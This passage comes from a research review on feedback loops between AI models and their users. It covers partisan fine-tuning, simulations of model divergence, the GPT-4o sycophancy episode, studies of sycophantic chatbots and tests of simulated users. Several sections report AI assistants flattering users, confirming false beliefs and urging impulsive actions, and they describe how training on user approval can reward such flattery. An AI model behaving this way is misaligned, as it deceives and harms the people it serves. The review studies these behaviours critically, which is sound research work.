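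The simulated users were more uniform than real partisans. If 51% of Democrats chose one option in the survey and 49% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. Törnberg and colleagues call the 90/10 split a stress test, not an estimate of how divided real audiences are.

The researchers then asked both copies 160 survey questions that were not used in training, again choosing the most divisive ones available. The table shows how often the copies chose different answers. The main figures are averages of five runs.

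| Model | Main training | Weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The same partisan feedback had little effect when training was weaker, with one pass through the data instead of two and a third of the learning rate. The result therefore depends heavily on how strongly a developer trains the model on feedback.

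Some of the differences were not political. The researchers measured political direction by subtracting each chosen answer's support among Republicans from its support among Democrats, then compared the two copies. The copy with the Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average in all five runs for all three models. For any one model, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the gap was small. The values that Törnberg and colleagues carry over into their simulation correspond to average gaps of 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points under the main training. A gap of about 4.5 points would result if, on one question in nine, one copy chose an answer that Democrats favor by 20 points and the other chose one that Republicans favor by 20 points, with no partisan difference on the rest. Many of Qwen's changed answers must therefore have had little political meaning or pointed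 the other way.

The changes extended to new subjects. When the researchers removed a whole area, such as economic policy, from training and tested only on that area, the two Qwen copies still differed on 39.8% of questions, and the political direction held in every run. For Mistral, the direction carried over reliably only in some areas, mainly economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, it varied with the subject and the wording of the prompt.

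### Pooling the feedback

A developer could prevent the copies from separating by drawing their feedback from the same people. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each partisan audience with users drawn from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered differently | 31.9% | 21.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

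Each figure comes from a single run, but a companion test gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. In that test, the copies differed on 20.6% of questions with 10 simulated users per question, 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The researchers interpret this increase as the copies growing further apart with more feedback. But the 20-user setting is the same as the unpooled setting in the table, where the copies differed on 31.9% of questions. Two runs of the same design therefore differed by 5 points, nearly as much as each step in the companion test. The 28-point drop from pooling is much larger and is unlikely to be chance.

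With full pooling (the last column), both copies learned from the same population through separate random draws and still disagreed on 3.8% of questions. Some of the disagreement in the main experiment, which never trained two copies on the same kind of audience, is probably random in the same way.

The table also gives a rough idea of the effect of more realistic audiences. If there were only two models to choose from, a choice gap of 19.9 points would give each model an audience split about 60 to 40, rather than 90 to 10. Feedback that is 75% pooled has a similar mix, and at that level the copies differed on 10.0% of questions, about 6 points more than with full pooling.

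### From measurement to simulation

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models to study how choice and training affect each other over many cycles, which neither experiment shows. Most simulations described so far use a language model, if at all, to play the user or serve recommendations inside the loop. The researchers instead measured how real language models respond to feedback and put that response into a simple equation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) similarly combines data on how AI writing tools alter the opinions people express with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but it does not include retraining.

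In the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, every user has a fixed political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half are centered on −0.4 and half on 0.4. The models start close to 0 with small random differences. In each of 100 cycles, a user picks a model with a probability that falls with its political distance from her:

chance of choosing a model ∝ e^(−*k* × distance)

A higher *k* means that users care more about political fit. Each model then moves toward the average feedback from the users who chose it, while regularization pulls it back toward neutral:

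next position = position + η × (average feedback − position) − *w* × position

The researchers calculate η, the model's responsiveness, from the fine-tuning experiments. In the simulation, two opposite 90/10 audiences average −0.32 and 0.32, a distance of 0.64. If the trained copies differ by 3.2 percentage points in partisan support, the researchers divide 0.032 by 0.64 to get 0.05, their standard value. The main training gave values from 0.038 to 0.070, and the weaker training gave about 0.018.

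This calculation treats a gap in survey support as a distance on the simulation's political scale, an equivalence that is assumed rather than measured. It also applies the effect of one round of training to all 100 cycles, although nobody retrained a model on the audience its previous version had attracted. Finally, the equation updates the latest version of the model in each cycle. If a developer instead restarted from the same neutral model each cycle and used only the newest feedback, a model with η at 0.05 would never move more than 5% of the way to its audience, and the spiral could not start. In Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, restarting mostly stopped the growth of a trait, which suggests that this choice matters in practice too.

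### Shuffled feedback and the other control arms

With the standard settings, the four models moved apart and their audiences became more politically distinct. The researchers define amplification as the final distance between models divided by the initial distance. For a comparison without the loop, they shuffle the feedback.

Suppose that Ana and Ben, on the left, choose model A and give feedback of −0.4 and −0.3, while Chloe and Dev, on the right, choose model B and give 0.3 and 0.4. Each model's target is the average of its feedback, so model A's is −0.35 and model B's is 0.35. The shuffled arm keeps the choices, the audiences and the overall mix of feedback the same, but the program reassigns the four feedback values at random. Model A might get −0.4 and 0.3, for an average of −0.05, and model B's average would then be 0.05. The shuffle removes only the connection between a model and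 its own audience's feedback. In this arm, the differences between the models largely disappeared.

In the pooled arm, every model gets the average of all users' feedback, which a company could do in practice. Pooling also suppressed the divergence. Increasing *w* from 0.01 to 0.05 dampened the divergence, and giving users a tendency to return to their last model strengthened it.

Törnberg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.974 between the models' initial and final positions, and they describe the process as strongly path-dependent. The correlation shows that the models keep their order, but it would be just as high if all the differences shrank in proportion, so it isn't evidence that the differences grew.

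### Where differences grow and where they fade

A rough calculation for small differences shows what decides between growth and damping. Users in this simulation are on average about 0.41 from the center. If the positions of all four models average out at 0 and one of them sits at 0.10, its audience averages about 0.41 × *k* × 0.10. With *k* at 4, this is 0.16, so the audience is further right than the model and pulls it outward, to 0.102 in the next cycle. With *k* at 2, the audience averages only 0.08 and the model slips back to 0.098. In general, small differences grow if

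0.41 × *k* > 1 + *w*/η

*k* has to exceed about 2.9 with the standard settings, about 3.8 with the weaker training (η = 0.018), and about 4.9 with the stronger pull toward neutral.

The experiment with 1,884 people doesn't determine *k*, because the same choices could come from strong reactions to small political differences or weak reactions to large ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore assume two values for how different the systems seemed to users:

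| Choice gap between the parties | *k* if the perceived difference is 0.10 | *k* if it is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points | 2.02 | 4.03 |

Only the last of the four values is above 2.9, so by this calculation the other three lead to fading differences. The main simulation is based on the last value and uses 4.0. The researchers acknowledge that 4.0 is near the top of the range and that the human data are consistent with scenarios on both sides of the boundary.

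Loyalty could change that, because if users return to their last model as often as the participants did, small political preferences build up in the audiences over several cycles. The boundary then falls to about 1.8, which would turn two of the three fading scenarios into growing ones. But some participants may have returned because a model suited their politics, in which case the simulation counts the same preference twice.

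Even below the boundary, the loop preserves some of the initial difference. With *k* at 2 and no loyalty, about 15% of it remains after 100 cycles, compared with almost none when the feedback is shuffled.

### The link nobody has tested

The spiral also requires users to notice the differences that feedback creates and to choose accordingly. Törnberg and colleagues say they haven't shown this. Their participants chose among existing products that already had reputations, not between the two trained copies. Asking participants to choose between the copies with the labels hidden would test this directly.

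Related evidence is mixed on whether users respond to the content of models' answers. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which 10,007 Americans judged answers from 24 models. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people noticed, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them, which suggests that content matters to users. But according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the same researchers, people judged Grok's answers to contentious questions to be the most left-wing of all. If Republicans prefer Grok anyway, its name may influence them more than its answers do. However, Grok has since changed, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found Grok 4.3 significantly more conservative than Grok 3.

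If users choose models by reputation, each model's audience could still make it more different from the others, but these new differences would not further affect which users choose which model. The differences between models would then level off.

A single model could also adapt to each user, which would give people less reason to switch. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labeled with the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of unseen questions, and Qwen to 3–4%. This reversed the models' order in the main experiment. In products, the effect looks small so far. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked ChatGPT election questions with its memory on and off. Memory moved the answers toward the user's party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

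### Whether separation is harmful

Models that specialize can serve people well. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study groups of users who move to whichever service predicts best for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. They prove that in every stable outcome, meaning one the system returns to after a small disturbance, each group uses a single service. They also find that more services lead to more accurate predictions for users. For example, jazz fans and metal fans both benefit if one music service learns jazz and another learns metal.

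*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome, assuming that people sometimes choose a service out of habit and otherwise choose the most accurate one. If they choose out of habit at least half the time, a service can end up fitting its regular users perfectly while its error for everyone else is arbitrarily large. This is a sampling loop, like the one in which a voice assistant loses its non-native speakers. In a test on census data, one such model was about 60% accurate across the whole population at predicting whether people had jobs, while a model trained on everyone was about 79% accurate.

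Their remedy is for a service to question its rivals' models and learn from the answers. This raised the trapped model's accuracy to about 78%, and in a separate test, about 50 questions produced most of the gain. The result depends on knowing which rival is good for which users, though moderate mistakes about this did little harm. Unlike pooling, the remedy doesn't require competing companies to share their users' feedback, which Törnberg and colleagues expect to be hard to arrange. But political questions have no correct answer to copy, so a company would still have to decide whose views its model should reflect.

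Pooling also carries a risk, because if every model learned from everyone's feedback, the market would come to resemble the single adviser in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, which learns from the whole population and repeats what it learns back to everyone. Neither simulation can show which danger is greater, since Qiu and colleagues' has changing beliefs but only one adviser, while the other has competing models but users who never change their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) partly addresses this gap with a mathematical model in which users' values and the AI change together, and the AI keeps pulling users back toward their earlier values.

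## Evidence from deployed systems and human participants

In simulations, researchers can observe every step of a feedback loop at once, but in studies of real people they usually observe only one or two. A company's own account of an update that went wrong is the most complete record, and trials that measure only how a chatbot or news feed affects its users are the least complete.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

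On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the ratings could have done harm by diluting that signal, without dominating the training.

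OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn thumbs up will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

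By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when user trials go well. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models first with volunteers, and let users choose among several personalities.

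This is close to a full deployment cycle in a real product. People rated answers, OpenAI used the ratings in training, and the next version behaved worse. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report on a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering version before another could be trained on reactions to it, so the episode can't show whether the flattery would have grown over further cycles. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals that exposed the problem, so users' reactions probably helped to end it as well as cause it.

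### Users' messages before and after an update

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of a feedback loop over a longer period. They used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models on one website over a year. They reasoned that if people and models keep feeding each other the same ideas, users' messages should become less diverse, and each new model version should speed up that loss of diversity.

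They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad subjects near the trunk. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. To score a set of messages, one takes pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) / log(tree size)

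The score is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, it is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair has 100 concepts.

This score is very sensitive to repetition. If 99 pairs in 100 in the same tree are completely unrelated and one pair is identical, the average inside the logarithm is about 101, and the score again falls to 0.5. A fairly small number of people sending near-identical messages could therefore change it a lot. Qiu and colleagues removed conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, but this filter would miss shorter or rarer repetition.

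Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rise may come from people learning to use a versatile tool in more ways. The diversity of all concepts taken together fell in both groups.

The results at version changes are more consistent. The researchers could test three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5, and the slope of the main diversity measure decreased at all three. They describe these changes as sudden drops, but their method tests for a change in slope, so it would also give a positive result if diversity kept rising more slowly after an update. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, other diversity measures gave mixed results, and one showed a change upward.

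The same pattern could appear if new versions attract people with narrower interests. To address this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's use over time, controlling for time, language and several other factors. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and it narrowly missed significance on the main measure (p = 0.07). The fall could still have other explanations, because people may have changed how they divided their work between the two models over time, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap in the middle.

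Even if updates do affect what users write, that would establish only half of the loop. People reply to what a model writes, so a version with a new style can change their messages within the same conversation, whatever data it was trained on. WildChat contains no information about how the models were trained. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occur, and they call for randomized experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run. For example, a company could keep a random half of its users on the old version for a few months.

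Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took a smaller step in a 2026 pilot by analyzing about 250,000 coding conversations for the evaluation group METR. The conversations came from a period that included a model release, so METR could compare usage before and after. Without a group that stays on the old model, though, such a comparison has much the same weakness as WildChat.

### People who learn from a model that learned from people

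*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports laboratory experiments with 1,401 participants in total, in which the researchers could control who learned from whom. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

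The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of the sets as "more sad". The increase came from the inconsistency of the human answers. When the researchers gave the network correct labels with a 3-point bias toward "sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they gave it random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad, because the bias was the only pattern that could improve its predictions. Taori and Hashimoto's always-nurse model behaved the same way for the same reason.

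Fifty new people then did the task, and after each answer they saw the network's answer to the same faces. Over six blocks of trials, the share of "more sad" responses among their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer on each trial, rose from 51% to 61%. The share averaged 56%, compared with 50% before they had seen any of the network's answers. That is a large effect (*d* = 0.84, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals, and 0.2 counts as small).

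When another group saw answers from people instead of the network, their judgments didn't change significantly. Two more groups received false information about the source:

| Answers came from | Participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

The more biased answers and the label "AI" therefore both contributed. People changed their answer in 33% of cases when an AI disagreed with them and in 11% when a person did.

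The effect was weaker in other tasks. In one, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised their own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points (*d* = 0.28). An accurate algorithm made them more accurate by a similar proportion. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although the two were equally strong.

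A third experiment, with 100 people, used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed White men. After briefly seeing such pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

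In the faces experiment, people's answers were used to train a network, which then changed other people's answers. The researchers did not close the loop by training a second network on those changed answers. For the bias to keep growing, the second network would have to amplify it again, and people would have to keep following the network. People can also correct themselves. In the first group, the bias was mostly confined to the first quarter of the trials and then nearly disappeared. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias people learned from the network would last beyond the session.

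### Which conversations users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study by Anthropic staff and outside colleagues, examined how often chats with Claude put users' own judgment at risk. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three risks. In reality distortion, the assistant confirms or creates false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant. In action distortion, the assistant makes personal decisions or writes personal messages that the user adopts unchanged.

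Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe action distortion appeared in about one in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. But at a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion. Moderate or severe risk of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software.

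These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier could meet it while often confusing "moderate" with "severe". Sharma and colleagues also mostly measured the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

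In cases of reality distortion, a user usually offered a belief, the assistant emphatically confirmed it, and the user built a larger belief on that confirmation. In most of these cases, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. Outright invention was uncommon. The spiral of flattery that Chandra and colleagues simulated therefore also occurs in real chats, again without retraining. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reported on an analysis of delusional users that also found that chatbots often reinforced their beliefs. Because the sample was chosen for delusions, it can't show how common this is.

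Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was still above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but far below average where they had acted on advice or adopted a moral judgment against their own values, often because they had already expressed regret. Approval seems to fall when users notice the harm, and those who have adopted a false belief generally don't notice it.

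A company that used these ratings directly as a reward could therefore strengthen the wrong behavior, as happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated users. This isn't certain, because training compares different answers to the same request, while this analysis compares different conversations. Suppose that people who want comfort give a thumbs up 90% of the time whatever the answer, and people with a coding problem do so 70% of the time. Comforting conversations will then have better ratings, but training on those ratings wouldn't favor a comforting answer over an honest one. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because people asking about the same subject also differ in how readily they approve.

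They also tested a preference model, a program that learns from comparisons which answers to reward. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky answers, and the preference model selected the answer it scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the selected answer was risky. So this preference model didn't have the strong tilt toward risky answers that the raw ratings suggest, but it wouldn't correct a risky tendency either.

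Risky conversations also became more common among the rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10% throughout. A shift toward personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more open about their problems. Or, as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, users may have rated fewer ordinary conversations, which would leave personal ones with a larger share. The study covers what the assistant wrote, how users reacted and how both changed over a year, but it doesn't trace the effect of any rating on a later model.

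### Weeks of use in randomized trials

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week randomized trial with 1,364 Americans. Randomization can separate the effect of sycophancy from existing differences between people who seek it and people who don't. Participants either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions, or had no sessions. The researchers chose problems in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm.

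People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic version than among users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70 (*d* = 0.20). They spent just as much time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not differ significantly.

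These effects were small and mostly persisted rather than grew. The shift toward asking the AI appeared early and then held. Among the measures taken after each session, only participants' sense that the AI understood them kept rising, and it rose fastest with the sycophantic version, even though the system kept no memory between sessions. Because the model did not change during the trial, the trial isolates the model's influence on people and excludes the effects of a company retraining it on their reactions.

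Another of the team's experiments fills part of that gap. Five hundred people had short conversations with all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Unlike Anthropic's ratings, this experiment had the same person compare different responses to the same problem, and participants still tended to prefer agreement. The result also gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's plan to let users pick a personality would remedy sycophancy.

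People may dislike correction more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also rated the ordinary version of the assistant higher than the objective one, and not significantly differently from the sycophantic versions. If this pattern holds generally, training on approval would work against attempts to make a model more candid, but might not make it more and more flattering.

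Approval and harm can also rise together. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Sycophantic answers made people trust the AI more and made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. These effects can follow a single conversation, so a later thumbs up would come from someone the model had already influenced.

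Other trials varied how much people used chatbots, or what kind they used. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely (p = 0.03) and saw more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use. Most participants used AI mainly for practical work, so flattery is unlikely to be the main reason for the effect. Some said they had asked other people for help instead. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers.

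A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, summarized in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found no significant effect of the chatbot conditions it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Using the chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, but here too the causation may run the other way. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right.

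### Feeds and political polarization

Researchers have tested recommender systems on real users for longer, and much of the debate concerns political polarization. The results are weaker than many simulations suggest. In a 2023 study, Guess and colleagues changed a social network's algorithm to show people less reshared content. Surveys found no reduction in polarized opinions, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes the field evidence as mixed, with little effect on attitudes in large experiments that altered people's feeds.

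More recent experiments have found some effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reordered consenting users' feeds with five alternative algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarization. Three of ten outcomes changed significantly, including polarization, which fell. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that an experiment on X had stronger effects on hostility toward political opponents than the earlier experiments at Meta.

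These experiments change what people see and then measure their attitudes, but they generally don't follow how people's changed behavior alters later rankings. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) is an exception. It tested rankings that respond to engagement in a controlled experiment, where personalization combined with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarized and increased the consumption of extreme content. This is better evidence about a feedback loop than a one-time change to a feed can provide, but it comes from an artificial setting.

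A null result from an experiment on a live platform also doesn't rule out that the feed has changed society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that a person whom a platform has already polarized may not become more moderate just because her feed improves. Her friends, local politicians and newspapers also keep responding to everyone else's unchanged feeds. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand people can estimate the effect on them while the rest of society stays the same, but not how society would differ if nobody had ever had that feed.

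## How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulation can forecast a system's effects on people only if its simulated users behave as real people would under the same system. Researchers can check this by comparing simulated and real users on single choices, group averages, or change over time after repeated exposure.

A simulation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose 30% of the grocer's customers accept a suggested bottle of chili oil. A simulation in which 30% accept has the right average, even if it is wrong about which customers they are. If it identifies the right customers, it may still fail to predict that half of them will be tired of chili by next year. Claims about amplification depend most on matching change over time, which few studies have tested.

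### Single choices

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The models read a user's history and predicted what the user did next, such as whether they liked a video, how long they watched it, or what they wrote to customer service. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, the best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55. Three people scored 56.11 on a sample of the same tasks, so much of this behavior is hard for people to predict too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

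Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gave 1,000 simulated users 20 items each and asked which ones their human counterparts had chosen. In the MovieLens data, they recognized 79% of the right films when half the list was right, but only 38% when one film in ten was. The reported accuracy in the harder test is 71%, yet a program that answered "no" to every film would be right 90% of the time. (The figures also don't fit together, since the other reported scores imply an accuracy of about 93%.)

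### Too active, too alike and too polite

Chen and colleagues found that simulated users' errors tend to point in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in a large group. Real users gave a positive response, such as a like, in fewer than 10% of cases, and the models greatly overestimated this rate. The models also made people too similar. The typical variation within one person's record was 0.29 times the typical difference between people for real users, compared with 0.7 to 0.87 times for simulated users.

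Near-identical simulated users are a particular problem for studies of whether recommenders make people more alike. A recommender that learns from such users will tend to recommend similar things to everyone, and researchers may then conclude that the recommender caused a similarity that came from the simulated users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The same AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which tended to supply all the details at once and rarely expressed annoyance. About 49% of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were polite, compared with 15% of people's. On an index of overall similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7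 when compared with one another.

Simulated users also differ from real ones outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks. It took first steps toward narrowing the gap by combining pairs of simulators with different strengths.

### When another model gives another result

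Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had 12 models play 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had rated a political statement, seen other people's ratings, and then had a chance to revise their own. The models' first ratings only loosely matched those of the people they played, with a correlation of 0.31 at best.

The simulated users also conformed to the group more than real people did. Proma and colleagues correlated the distance between a participant's view and the group's average with how far the participant then moved. The correlation was about 0.33 for people and averaged 0.47 for models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. One small Llama model reached 0.55, while one small Qwen model hardly responded to the group (−0.02). The study treated each round as a separate sample, so these figures don't include any errors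 that would build up over several rounds.

In longer simulated discussions, whether polarization lasts or disappears can depend on which model plays the people. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) simulated people with firm views on a contested policy. Without debate, every simulated person stayed on their side for 20 rounds in all five models tested. When they debated, the opposing camps survived under GPT-4.1, partly survived under Claude Sonnet 5, and dissolved under GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

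Better instructions may not make simulated users more like real ones. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors moved closer to those of real people, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Four years of young people's listening

*From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) tested change over time directly, using five years of music listening by 1,262 people who were between 12 and 25 at the start, including 42 who were 13. The researchers counted only artists who were new to a listener and whom the listener then played at least five times.

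The researchers trained a recommender on the first six months of data. In each simulated week after that, it offered every listener ten artists, the listener picked at least one, and the researchers retrained it on the picks. They ran 235 of these weekly cycles, covering the next four and a half years.

The simulated listeners follow a theory of human memory called ACT-R. The pull of a genre on a listener is the sum of

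*t*^(−*d*)

over her earlier encounters with it, where *t* is the number of hours since each one. If *d* is 0.5, an encounter 100 hours ago adds 0.1 and one 10,000 hours ago adds 0.01. A higher *d* gives more weight to recent listening, and a lower one to long-standing habits. The researchers tried six values of *d* and chose the one that best reproduced each person's listening in the first six simulated months. This slowed the decline in the match but hardly improved its average, so some of the apparent differences between listeners may have been chance.

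To compare real and simulated listening, they calculated how similar the mix of genres was over four weeks, with 1 meaning identical. These are the results for the 13-year-olds:

| | First four weeks | One year later | At age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of real and simulated genres | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| Share of "Alternative" artists, real | 17.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| Share of "Alternative" artists, simulated | 21.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
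| New artists in four weeks, real | 13.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| New artists in four weeks, simulated | 18.7 | 18.8 | 8.9 |

The simulated children chose about as much Alternative music at 17 as at 13, while the real children chose less. Real younger listeners drifted further from their early tastes than older ones did, and the simulation largely failed to reproduce this difference. But the match between real and simulated listening declined at every age, so the problem isn't specific to children.

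Real and simulated listeners' tastes changed by about the same amount but in different directions. An average can hide this failure if it measures only the amount of change. Over the whole period, real listeners' genres had an average similarity of 0.632 to those of their first six months, compared with 0.646 for simulated listeners, so the simulation looks excellent by that measure.

The 0.632 is also the score of a much simpler forecast, that all listeners will keep the mix of genres from their first six months. The simulation scored 0.625 over roughly its first half-year and then got worse, so the simple forecast would have predicted these people's listening better. The simple forecast has a slight advantage in this comparison because it draws on about 177 artists per listener, while four weeks of simulated picks cover far fewer and are noisier. Small samples may also explain part of the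 decline in the table, since the real children found fewer new artists each year.

The study also doesn't test the listening model alone, because real listeners found music outside this recommender, for instance through friends, while simulated ones could pick only what it offered. If the real children had used it for four years, their tastes might have developed differently.

To make simulated users change more realistically, *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each one evolving internal states that represent things like fatigue and shifting preferences, and calibrates them on real activity logs. These users matched real behavior better than prompted language models did over the periods tested, but that doesn't establish how they would behave over years.

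### How a small error grows

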